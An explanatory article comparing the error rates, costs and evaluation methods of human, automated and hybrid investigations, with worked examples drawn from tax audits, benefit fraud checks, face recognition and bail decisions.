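# Human, automated and hybrid investigation: how their error rates compare

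## How can an investigation be divided between people and machines?

An investigation is an inquiry into whether something is wrong, such as whether a tax return understates income, a benefit claim is false, a card payment is fraudulent, or a face on a camera belongs to a particular suspect. People used to do all of this work. Police forces, tax offices, benefit agencies, banks and auditors now share it with software, and the split varies between offices and often between cases.

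The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, reported 10 uses of artificial intelligence in August 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 126 in June 2025, and ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reported 225 in December 2025. These counts overstate how much investigating the software does. The June 2025 list included chatbots and programs that rewrite old computer code, and 77 of its 126 entries were still in development.

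People and software both sometimes accuse the innocent and miss the guilty. An arrangement, meaning a fixed division of the work between people and software, can reduce one of these errors while increasing the other. Comparing arrangements therefore starts with identifying which tasks people do and which tasks software does.

### Five steps

Most investigations have five steps. First, an office chooses which cases to look at from all the returns, payments or faces it could examine. It then ranks them, because staff rarely have time for every case. Next, it gathers evidence, such as letters, bank records or interviews. It uses that evidence to decide whether, for example, a return is wrong. Finally, it imposes any consequence, such as a tax bill, a frozen account or an arrest.

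Software can be used at any of the five stages. At the IRS, machine-learning models pick out anomalies in tax returns, and the agency then sorts those returns into groups and compares them with other data to find the high risks. A pilot program would add an AI agent at a later stage. Jim Clifford, the official in charge of return integrity, described the plan in FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. The agent would read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and hand it to an employee, who would make the decision. Software would thus help with choosing, ranking and gathering evidence. "Automated fraud detection" would be a fair name for the whole process, but it omits the employee's decision, which matters most to the taxpayer.

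An older IRS program automates the steps that follow case selection. The IRS's *Automated Correspondence Exam (ACE) Processing Overview* (2025), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, covers audits that the agency conducts by mail, many of them about the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Each week ACE takes in files of cases that other filters have already picked. It opens a record, computes the tax and generates the first letter. If the taxpayer does not reply, ACE prepares the statutory notice of deficiency, the formal notice of extra tax, and then closes the case. A coordinator or clerk runs the closing program, but no examiner looks at the return.

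"Automated" describes a step in an investigation, so it helps to ask which step is meant. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that machines can take over into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argued that a system can automate each to a different degree. They also pointed out that automation changes the work left to people, an effect that an office can miss if it counts only the tasks it has handed over. The steps also depend on each other. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for ranking returns, because it might no longer have the staff to audit the returns at the top of the list.

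### Six arrangements

Six arrangements cover most of what offices do.

- A person alone. A restaurant inspector picks a kitchen she has doubts about, visits it and writes the fine.
- Software alone. A spam filter deletes a message and nobody looks at it.
- Software flags, a person decides. This is the usual design for IRS compliance tools, by GAO's account: a program gives a return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to pursue it.
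- A person decides, software checks. A clerk approves an expense claim, and the accounting program then warns that the receipt matches one the firm has already paid. The IRS procurement office has something close to this, a tool that helps check contract records against policy.
- Deferral. A bank's card system approves most payments, blocks the most suspicious ones, and passes the doubtful middle to an analyst.
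- Independent judgements that a formula combines. An examiner and a matching program each rate the same two photographs, neither with access to the other's rating, and the office averages the two.

The last four are hybrid arrangements, since both a person and software affect how a case comes out. All four have "a human in the loop", but the person has different information in each. An official who receives only flagged returns can clear an honest taxpayer, but she cannot catch a cheat whose return the software passed over, because she never sees it. An examiner who rates every pair of photographs before learning the software's score does see the cases the software misses, though the office pays for her time on every pair. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, between "sequential"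 teams, where one member has to wait for the other's output, and "pooled" teams, where members decide separately and their results are then combined.

Deferral needs a rule for which cases go to a person. The rule can be as simple as a list of filters. ACE suspends automatic processing of any case that triggers one, and also sends a case to an examiner if the taxpayer replies in writing. A model can also learn the rule through training. In *learning to defer*, which *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) credits to Madras and colleagues, a model estimates for each case whether to make the decision or leave it to a person, taking into account that person's strengths and weaknesses.

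ACE also shows that a system's label can depend on which cases are considered. Across all its cases it is deferral, but for taxpayers who never wrote back it is software alone. Any error rate for such a system therefore depends on whether the count includes taxpayers who wrote back, those who didn't, or both.

### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 tax returns, of which 50 contain a real error, and a program that flags 135. The numbers are invented.

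| | Return has a real error | Return is honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Program passes it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The 95 honest returns that the program flagged are false positives, and the 10 bad returns that it passed are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of honest returns that were flagged, 95 of 950, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of bad returns that were passed, 10 of 50, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, 40 of 135, or about 30%.

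The 10% matters to an honest taxpayer because it is her chance of being flagged. An auditor reviewing a flagged file needs the 30%, which is the share of flags that are correct. Bank compliance staff often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that turn out to be false, which would be 70% in this table, so it helps to check which figure someone is quoting.

The same program's precision rises and falls with the base rate. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 returns are bad. The program still catches 80% of them, or 8, and still flags 10% of the honest ones, which is now 99. Precision drops to about 7%. The effect is harshest when police search for one face in a large collection of photographs. Edakoth and colleagues put the false positive rate of modern face recognition below one in a million comparisons on images typical of government use. Yet at one in a million, a search through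 ten million photographs of other people would produce about ten wrong matches, and the right person may not be in the collection at all.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, hides most of this. The program in the table classifies 895 returns correctly (40 plus 855), so it is 89.5% accurate. A program that flagged nothing would classify 950 correctly and be 95% accurate, but it would never catch anyone. ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the reverse example: if 90% of incoming mail is spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine mail through.

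Clifford told FedScoop that the IRS is "99% accurate" in thwarting attempted identity theft refund fraud. If he meant that the agency stops 99% of attempts, its false negative rate is impressively low, but the figure doesn't measure how many honest refunds it held up. If he meant that the agency treats 99% of all returns correctly, the claim is much weaker, because if one return in 200 were fraudulent, an agency that stopped no fraud would still score 99.5%.

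All of these figures need a ground truth, an independent standard for calling a decision right or wrong. In the table, the right answers were given. In practice an office may have to rely on an audit finding, a court ruling or a confession, and it usually learns the truth only about the cases it chose to investigate. An audit finding can be weak evidence. The IRS ends a no-reply audit with extra tax due, and a statistician could count it as an error found, but a taxpayer who moved house and never saw the letter may have filed an honest return. The ICO also warns that where no objective answer exists, as with whether a post is offensive, a system can look highly accurate when it only reproduces the average opinion of the people who labelled the test data.

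An error profile gives the rates of both kinds of error and shows how they vary across types of case and groups of people. Suppose 200 of the 950 honest taxpayers are self-employed, and 60 of the 95 false positives fall on them. Their false positive rate is 30% and everyone else's is under 5%, so the overall rate of 10% describes neither group. Profiles also go out of date as people change their behaviour, sometimes in response to the system, so an office that checked its software against last year's taxpayers cannot assume that the same rates hold for this year's.

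### Three kinds of software

Fixed rules are the simplest kind of automation. A programmer writes a condition, and the software finds every case that meets it. Several of the case types that go through ACE start this way, for instance when more than one taxpayer claims the same dependent. Indian tax offices do the same on a larger scale. According to The New Indian Express' *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance*, their systems compare sales tax returns with electronic invoices and transport documents, and flag credits claimed on purchases from suppliers whose registration the state later cancelled. Officers still have to verify the facts. Even a rule that detects its condition with complete reliability can leave a case unresolved. When two separated parents both claim a child, the software correctly identifies the conflict but doesn't show which parent is entitled to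 the claim.

Statistical scoring and matching software produces a number, whereas a rule gives a yes or no. A risk score uses patterns in past cases to estimate how likely a return is to be wrong. A face matcher turns each photograph into a mathematical template and computes how similar two templates are. Someone must set a threshold, and the software treats everything above it as a hit. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so two agencies can buy the same matcher and get very different error rates because they chose different thresholds. Edakoth and colleagues note that a search through a whole collection needs a higher threshold than a one-to-one passport check to keep the chance of a false match the same.

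AI agents are the newest kind. They use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to gather evidence and write it up. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) defines an investigation agent as one that collects evidence on a single case and returns a verdict with written reasons. In the credit card system of *FAA Framework* (2025), one agent plans each step from the evidence so far, a second writes the code to carry it out, and a third interprets charts and other images. The planner stops when no further line of inquiry seems likely to change its assessment. A "detective" agent then assesses whether the case is legitimate, and another writes the report. The agents in *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) have a narrower job. They draft suspicious activity reports, which banks use to tell the authorities about possible money laundering, and human investigators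 review and refine the drafts.

Agents can make a mistake that a score cannot, because an agent's summary can leave out the one document that mattered. A reviewer who reads only the summary has no way to notice. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* still treats it as an open question whether an agent's verdict improves on the score that raised the alert.

### Two measures of efficiency

Staff time per case is the number of hours people spend divided by the number of cases the office handles. In fiscal 2021 the IRS opened 515,612 mail audits with about 1,143 examiners, or roughly 450 audits per examiner, according to figures on the website of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the agency's internal ombudsman for taxpayers. That load makes sense only because software handled the audits unless the taxpayer wrote back, in which case an examiner took over. The measure is useful but can mislead, because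 an office can lower it simply by closing more cases that nobody has read.

Cost per real case found is everything the office spends, on staff and software, divided by the number of true offences or errors it uncovers. In the table's example, if an auditor needs two hours per return, costs $50 an hour and always reaches the right answer, checking the 135 flagged returns costs $13,500. If the program costs $2,500 to run, the total is $16,000, or $400 for each of the 40 real errors found. Checking all 1,000 returns by hand would cost $100,000 and find all 50 errors, at $2,000 each.

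Cost per real case found is meaningful only alongside the error profile, because it can be low even when the program misses most of the bad returns. If the office raised the threshold until the program flagged only ten returns, all of them truly wrong, the cost per find would fall to $350, but the program would miss 40 of the 50 bad returns. Neither figure includes the cost of mistaken audits to the 95 honest taxpayers.

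Good figures for either measure are scarce. IRS officials told GAO that spending on AI is hard to track because many projects share the same computing platforms. The agency estimated that its two main AI units spent over $58 million in fiscal 2024, excluding ongoing maintenance and some staff costs. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found none with a clean figure for the software's time per decision or its cost in dollars, though Gabani acknowledges that a search aimed at such figures might have found some.

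## What does a second reviewer do to the error rates?

When software and a person both examine a case, the office needs a rule for combining their findings. It can accuse a claimant only if both find fraud, or whenever either does. Requiring both leads to fewer false accusations but more missed fraud, while accepting either has the opposite effect. The size of these effects depends heavily on how often the person and the software make the same mistakes.

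### Two rules for combining opinions

In an invented example, a benefit office has 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 (1%) are fraudulent. The software catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claims. A person catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 20% of the honest claims.

If the software catches 90% of frauds and the person catches 80%, an office that requires both to flag a claim catches 90% × 80% = 72% of frauds. Its false positive rate is likewise the software's false positive rate multiplied by the person's. If one flag is enough, the office misses a fraud only when both miss it, which happens in 10% × 20% = 2% of cases.

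- Both must agree: the hit rate is s1 × s2, and the false positive rate is f1 × f2.
- Either suffices: the hit rate is 1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2), and the false positive rate is 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2).

In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) derived the same formulas for doctors who have two tests for one disease. The formulas assume independent errors. The person must be no more likely to wrongly flag an honest claim that the software flagged than one it passed, and no more likely to miss a fraud that the software missed than one it caught.

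| Arrangement | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claimants accused | Precision | Files a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 800 | 200 | 19,800 | 3.9% | 100,000 |
| Software alone | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 0 |
| Both must agree | 720 | 280 | 990 | 42.1% | 5,850 |
| Either suffices | 980 | 20 | 23,760 | 4.0% | 94,150 |

Requiring agreement cuts false accusations to a fifth of the software's total, but nearly triples the number of missed frauds. Even then, more than half of the people accused are innocent, because honest claims outnumber frauds by 99 to 1. Accepting either opinion as grounds for an accusation leaves only 20 frauds undetected, but it means accusing almost a quarter of all honest claimants.

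The last column follows from having the software check the claims first. If both reviewers must flag a claim, the person reads only the 5,850 that the software flagged, since her opinion could not change the outcome for the rest. If one flag is enough, she can skip those claims but must read the other 94,150. As Böttcher and colleagues point out for medical tests, running two tests in sequence gives the same error rates as running both on everyone, with fewer tests.

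### The reviewer's error rate on flagged cases

The person's 20% false positive rate came from ordinary honest claims, but under the "both" rule the only honest claims she sees are the 4,950 that the software flagged. Those are likely to be the ones that look most like fraud. So s2 and f2 in the formulas must be her rates on the cases that the software passes to her. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* likewise notes that when two tests are dependent, the second test's error rates differ according to the first test's result. Edakoth and colleagues found that volunteers reviewing face matches accepted from under 9% to 21% of false matches, depending on how strict a threshold had produced them.

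Suppose the reviewer accepts 60% of the software's false flags. Under the "both" rule, 2,970 honest people are then accused instead of the 990 the formula predicted, and precision falls from 42% to 19.5%. This can happen even if she still wrongly flags only 20% of honest claims overall. In that case, the correlation between her false positives and the software's is only about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means identical errors.

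The corrected formula adds a term for this overlap. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the general version, in which the false positive rate under "both" is f1 × f2 plus the covariance of the two sets of errors, or 1% + 2% = 3% in the example. Under "either", the covariance is subtracted, so false accusations fall from 23,760 to 21,780. Overlap therefore means that a second reviewer protects fewer honest claimants under "both", but also adds fewer false accusations under "either".

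Misses can overlap too, though in this example the effect is small. Böttcher and colleagues give limits that hold whatever the dependence between two tests. Under those limits, the "both" rule must catch between 700 and 800 frauds here, but it can accuse anywhere from none to 4,950 honest claimants. An office that knows only the two separate error rates can therefore predict fairly well how much fraud it will catch, but very little about how many honest claimants it will accuse.

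The errors of real tests often overlap more than in the example. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, used the records of patients in Oxford who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 people without cancer, the repeat test wrongly flagged 111, or 8.5%. It flagged 63, or 49%, of the 129 whom the original test had wrongly flagged. If the errors had been independent, it would have flagged about 11 of them. Repeating the same test is an extreme case, and a person and a program usually differ more than two runs of one test.

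*A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) also found strong overlap between two different ultrasound markers. Assuming the markers were independent made the "both" rule seem better at clearing healthy patients than it was, and worse at finding sick ones.

Two reviewers' errors are sometimes independent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two AI-text detectors on 1.77 million control pages, where every flag was a false positive. The detectors had 5,278 false positives in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But on pages where AI had been involved, they tended to miss the same ones, with a correlation of 0.27 on one test set. An office therefore has to check false positives and misses separately, by comparing how often both reviewers are wrong with the product of their individual error rates.

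### Why people and software make the same mistakes

A human reviewer can repeat a program's mistake, often because both use the same data. If an employer reports a worker's pay under the wrong month, the software finds a mismatch with the claim, and a reviewer who opens the file sees the same wrong figure. Sometimes both apply the same faulty rule. If an agency's rule wrongly spreads a year's wages evenly over every fortnight, a clerk who follows it carefully will confirm the program's mistake. In face searches, the software picks out the stranger who looks most like the suspect, and a person is most likely to confuse that same stranger with him.

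More careful reading of the same file does little about any of these. The reviewer needs something the software did not have, such as a phone call to the employer or a bank statement from the claimant. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A worker who ignores the overlap counts that evidence twice, once when she reads it herself and again when the AI's recommendation reflects it. In the model, if she otherwise trusts the AI fully, she can become less accurate as the AI improves once the overlap exceeds half. The model is idealised, but the mechanism is easy to recognise in an office where staff treat "the system flagged it too" as corroboration.

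A reviewer who works from the software's output may also repeat its errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. On questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong, panels of three unassisted people were right 36.7% of the time, while panels that first saw a list of the model's candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference, and none of the questions was an investigative case.

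The same data give a reason to use a person as the second reviewer: the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies. Prompting the models to behave differently may not close that gap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that language models and human forecasters also tended to err in the same direction, and that prompting the models to correct for human errors or argue against the human view did not reliably change this.

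How much this matters depends on the caseload. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) defends the independence assumption for easy cases, where human mistakes are rare and mostly random slips. That seems reasonable, but software that flags suspicious cases sends few easy ones to a reviewer.

### A better reviewer or a more cautious one?

Two offices could both report that their reviewers' false positive rate fell from 20% to 5%, one because it trained its staff to read payslips and the other because it told its staff to accuse nobody unless they were certain. Only the first office would have better reviewers.

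Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions made on noisy evidence, measures separately how well a reviewer can tell fraudulent files from honest ones and how suspicious she must be before she accuses. It assumes that each file gives her some level of suspicion. The levels for honest files form a bell curve, and those for fraudulent files form a second curve that is higher on the scale but overlaps the first. Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion above which she accuses, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Training increases d' by moving the curves apart, while an instruction to be certain changes only c.

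Both can be calculated from the two error rates:

- d' = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The reviewer in the example has a d' of 1.68 and a c of 0, so she leans neither way. The software's d' is 2.93. If the trained reviewers still catch 80% of frauds, their d' has risen to 2.49. The reviewers who merely became cautious still have a d' of 1.68, but their c has moved to 0.80 and they now catch only 52% of frauds. An office that counts complaints from wrongly accused claimants would see no difference between the two groups.

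Edakoth and colleagues calculated both measures for people reviewing false face matches. As the matcher's threshold became stricter, d' fell from 1.81 to 1.24 and c from 0.46 to 0.18. The fall in d' means the remaining false matches were harder to tell from true ones. The fall in c probably doesn't mean the reviewers became less cautious, because they saw all the pairs in random order. The researchers used the same true matches to calculate every figure, so a rise in wrongly accepted pairs was bound to lower both d' and c.

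If the errors are independent, the combined decision has a d' of 2.91, slightly less than the software's 2.93, so the "both" rule makes the office more cautious but no better at telling fraud from honesty. If the bell-curve model fits, the office could instead have raised the software's threshold until it wrongly flagged 1% of honest claims. Without anyone reading a file, it would then have caught 726 frauds and accused 990 honest claimants, compared with 720 and 990 with the reviewer.

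The reviewer can add more if she changes her criterion. There are 99 honest claims for every fraud before the software runs, but only 5.5 among flagged claims, so a flagged file needs less further evidence to justify an accusation. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the general rule, which is to replace the base rate with the probability of fraud given the flag. Suppose the office raises the software's threshold until it wrongly flags 2% of honest claims, and the reviewer clears only the claims that look clearly innocent, letting half of the false flags stand. The office still accuses 990 honest people, but it now catches 771 frauds, and she reads about 2,800 files instead of 5,850. This works only if she has evidence the software didn't use. If she reads the same data, a lenient criterion leads to the double counting that Kong and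 colleagues describe.

There is a limit to what any such tuning can achieve. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best sensitivity (d') a person can reach with a yes-or-no alert, assuming the person and the alert have unrelated information. If each has a d' of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the alert has a d' of 2 and the person 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. For the benefit office, their approximate formula gives the pair 3.15, compared with 2.93 for the software alone.

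Meyer and Kuchar also found that the gain is easy to lose. A person who trusts a weak alert too much can do worse than she would alone, and one who trusts a very good alert too little can do worse than the alert alone. The risk is smallest when the person and the alert are about equally good, which is also when combining them helps most.

### Which arrangement costs least?

Choosing between these arrangements requires putting a price on each kind of error. The expected cost of an arrangement is the number of missed frauds times the cost of a miss, plus the number of honest people accused times the cost of a false accusation, plus the number of files read times the cost of reading one. Suppose a missed fraud costs $5,000 and reading a file costs $25 (half an hour at $50 an hour). The table shows the total, in millions of dollars, as the cost of a false accusation rises.

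| Arrangement | False accusation costs $100 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 5.5 | 23.3 | 82.7 |
| Software alone | 1.0 | 5.5 | 20.3 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Both must agree, reviewer accepts 60% of false flags | 1.8 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| Either suffices, independent errors | 4.8 | 26.2 | 97.5 |
| Accuse nobody | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Software alone is cheapest until a false accusation costs about $264. Above that, requiring the software and the reviewer to agree is cheaper, because it spares 3,960 honest people from accusation. Beyond about $3,490, even the remaining 990 false accusations cost more than all the fraud, so accusing nobody is cheaper still. A second reviewer is worth having over a narrower range if she shares the software's errors. If she accepts 60% of its false flags, requiring agreement is cheapest only when a false accusation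 costs between about $530 and $1,160.

The "either" rule is never the best choice in this example. It catches 80 more frauds than software alone, but the extra reading costs $2.35 million, or more than $29,000 per additional fraud, not counting false accusations. The rule suits problems where a miss is catastrophic and a false alarm leads only to another look, such as screening bags at an airport.

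These results depend on whose losses the office counts. A wrongly accused claimant may lose rent money or spend months on an appeal, and neither appears in the office's budget. If the office counted only its own expenses, it might value a false accusation at the price of a letter, and on these figures it would then choose software alone. More checking is not always better, even when everyone's losses are counted. Fanshawe and colleagues report that early work on sequences of medical tests found that, for some combinations of costs and error rates, an extra test makes the whole sequence perform worse.

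### Spending a fixed amount of review time

A hybrid system can defer as many cases as staff have time to review, choosing those where a person's judgement would help most. This requires a score for each case and an estimate of how well the reviewer would do on it.

In this example, a miss still costs $5,000 and a false accusation costs $1,000. The software estimates the probability that each claim is fraudulent, then pays or accuses, whichever has the lower expected cost. With these costs, it accuses when the probability is above one in six. The reviewer's decision replaces the software's. As before, she catches 80% of frauds and wrongly accuses 20% of honest claimants.

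| Estimated chance of fraud | Automatic decision | Expected cost if automatic | Expected cost if she decides | Saving from review, after $25 for reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Pay | $25 | $204 | −$204 |
| 17% | Accuse | $830 | $336 | $469 |
| 40% | Accuse | $600 | $520 | $55 |
| 97% | Accuse | $30 | $976 | −$971 |

Sending her the near-certain claims would do harm, because her error rate on them is higher than the software's. Her time is most useful on claims close to one in six, where the software's decision could go either way. An office with time for 500 reviews would rank the claims by saving per minute and review the top 500. The "doubtful middle" that deferral sends to people therefore depends on the cost of each error, and may be far from 50%.

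The saving also depends on how often she errs on these particular claims. If she accepts 60% of false flags, the saving on the 17% claim drops from $469 to $137, and reviewing the 40% claim loses money.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a similar problem for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, where staff can recheck only some applications before the state pays. In one strategy, reviewers search for mistakes in the cases with the highest statistical risk scores. In a combined strategy, they first check specific discrepancies that an AI tool has flagged, in order of risk, and then turn to the riskiest unflagged cases. In the median state, bringing payment errors below 6%, the level at which federal penalties begin, cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with the combined strategy.

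Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary search of one part of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. The combined strategy stayed cheaper in most states when he varied these figures, but nobody has yet shown that an AI tool can flag SNAP errors this reliably. The simulation still gives a good reason to keep some staff time for unflagged cases, because the tool could not detect income that an applicant never reported. AI flags alone brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, while the combined strategy brought 26 below it.

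Deferral needs a score that identifies the software's own mistakes, which is hard to obtain. Shi and colleagues tested several confidence-based rules for choosing between a human's answer and a model's in 260 set-ups. A perfect rule would have raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. But even the best rule in each set-up, picked after the results were known, averaged 0.3 points below always using the human or the model, whichever was more accurate overall. The models' stated confidence was part of the problem. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right answer only about 73% of the time, and Google's Gemini's about 68%, while guessing would score 50%.

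## What evidence can show that one arrangement errs less than another?

The benefit-office example started with every error rate known. A real office has to measure its error rates, and it normally learns the truth about only some of its cases, so it can easily misjudge which arrangement errs less.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires each arrangement to handle the same cases. Suppose software settles 90,000 easy claims and gets 1% of them wrong, while staff settle 10,000 hard ones and get 10% wrong. The staff's error rate is ten times higher, but the office is still right to give them the hard claims if the software would have got 15% of those wrong. An office that can't put every case through every arrangement can assign cases at random, so that each arrangement gets a similar mixture.

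The correct answers used to count errors have to come from a source independent of the arrangements being compared. If an office treats its examiners' decisions as correct, the examiners' measured error rate is zero, and the software can at best match it. If the experts who set the correct answers have already seen the software's output, any mistake they accepted from it isn't counted.

A trial also needs three arms: the person alone, the software alone, and the two together. Suppose reviewers get 80% of cases right alone and 88% with software, while the software alone gets 92% right. The software makes the reviewers more accurate, but they overturn more of its good decisions than its bad ones, which a trial without the software-alone arm would miss. Without the person-alone arm, an office can't tell whether the software improved on what its staff already did.

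The trial has to report both error rates as well, because neither one alone can distinguish better reviewers from more cautious ones.

A fair comparison also holds cost equal. If the hybrid costs $40 a case and a person alone costs $25, the hybrid should be compared with a person given $40 worth of time. She might do just as well if she had time to call the employer, a step she usually has to skip.

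### When nobody checks the returns that look honest

The invented tax office in the first section had 1,000 returns, 50 of them wrong, and a program that flagged 135 returns, including 40 of the wrong ones. If the office audits only the flagged returns, and its auditors make no mistakes, its records will show 40 wrong returns, all caught by the program. The other ten will be recorded as correct because nobody audited them. The program's false negative rate will therefore appear to be zero, although it is actually 20%.

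The records do more damage when the office uses them to judge somebody else. Suppose an experienced inspector looks through all 1,000 returns and picks 100, of which 30 are wrong. The program had flagged 22 of those 30 and passed the other eight. Her true precision is 30%, the same as the program's, but the records list the eight as honest, so she scores only 22%. She found eight of the ten wrong returns that the program missed, and the office counts all eight as false accusations. If it then trains a new model on the same records, the model will learn that returns like those ten are safe.

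The tax office learns the truth only about cases that someone chose to investigate, which is known as the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse problem in bail hearings, where the court lacks the truth about people it acted against. A court that releases a defendant without bail finds out whether he returns for trial. If it demands cash bail, it never learns whether he would have returned without it.

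### Finding out about the unchecked cases

The most direct remedy is to audit some returns at random, including ones that raised no suspicion. In *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018) planned an experiment in Senegal that would select some firms at random for short audits, but limited capacity ruled out random selection for full audits.

Capacity is a serious obstacle because misses are rare among the returns that a decent program passes. In a version of the tax example with 100,000 returns, the program passes 86,500. If the office audits 500 of those at random and finds six bad ones, its best estimate is that the program missed about 1,040 bad returns, a false negative rate of 21%. With only six found, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 36%. At two hours an audit and $50 an hour, the office would have spent $50,000 on this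 imprecise estimate and audited 494 honest taxpayers. The estimate also leaves out anything auditors can't find, so a return that omits untraceable cash wages would still count as honest.

In blind re-examination, new examiners decide a sample of closed cases again, using only the evidence already on file and without knowing the first decision. This exposes careless reading and inconsistent standards, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake in the file itself, such as a misdated payslip. An office that reopens only cases in which it accused someone, as Michigan did with computer-made fraud findings against unemployment claimants, can find false positives but not wrongdoing it missed.

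An office can plant test cases to which it already knows the right answer. For example, it might copy a real return, remove $20,000 of income and see who notices. This measures misses cheaply, but only for the kinds of fraud that the designers thought of. Staff who recognise a test will take more care over it, and even unrecognised tests can change how staff work. If planted cases raise the share of fraudulent cases from 1% to 10%, reviewers may get used to finding fraud and become quicker to accuse. The office would then be measuring a lower threshold for accusation than reviewers normally use.

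Randomly assigning cases to a person, to software or to a hybrid makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't reveal the right answer in cases that nobody checks. If a tax office audits only the returns that each arrangement flags, it has no direct knowledge of whether the returns that each one passed were correct.

*The selective labels problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences in leniency among human decision makers to compare their decisions with software's. Suppose a court assigns arrestees to judges at random, and each judge sees 1,000. A lenient judge releases 900 and a strict one releases 700. The court knows how all 900 of the lenient judge's releases turned out. A researcher can therefore have software pick the 200 riskiest of them, treat those 200 as if they had stayed in jail, and compare the crimes of the remaining 700 with the crimes of the strict judge's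 700. If the software's group committed fewer, the software was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to hold.

The better result belongs to the lenient judge and the software together, because the judge had already removed 100 people before the software began, perhaps for reasons that only someone in the courtroom could see. The method can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, and it fails if the court gives certain judges the harder cases. In a tax office, the method would start with the inspector who audits the most, since she has the most returns with known answers.

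### Showing the recommendation at random

Ben-Michael and colleagues use a different experiment, in which a person decides every case but sees the software's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. This design suits courts and agencies whose rules require a human decision. The software produces a recommendation for every case, even when the person doesn't see it.

In bail decisions, a false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and a false negative is releasing someone who is then, for example, arrested again. The figures below are invented.

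| Per 1,000 arrestees | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again (false negatives) | 150 | 130 |
| Released, no new arrest | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |
| Needless cash bail (false positives) | Unknown | Unknown, but 20 fewer |

The last line follows from the random split, which gives both groups about the same number of harmless people. Each harmless person either goes free or gets cash bail needlessly. If judges with the recommendation released 20 more harmless people, they must have demanded needless bail from 20 fewer. The recommendation therefore prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases, 20 of each kind, although nobody can identify which individual bail decisions were needless.

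The total number of false positives remains unknown. The group with the recommendation contains at least 620 harmless people, and the judge-alone group contains at most 850, because police rearrested 150 of its 1,000 members. Judges alone therefore demanded needless bail from between 20 and 250 people. The false positive and false negative rates are also uncertain, because they divide errors by the number of harmless and risky people respectively. In this example, the false positive rate fell by between 2.4 and 3.2 percentage points, and the false negative rate by between 5 and 13.

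A tax office could use the same argument in reverse. If it showed its auditors risk scores for a random half of returns, and they found 20 more bad returns in that half than in the other, they must also have missed 20 fewer. The office would learn this without auditing any of the returns the auditors passed, provided the groups were large and the audits accurate.

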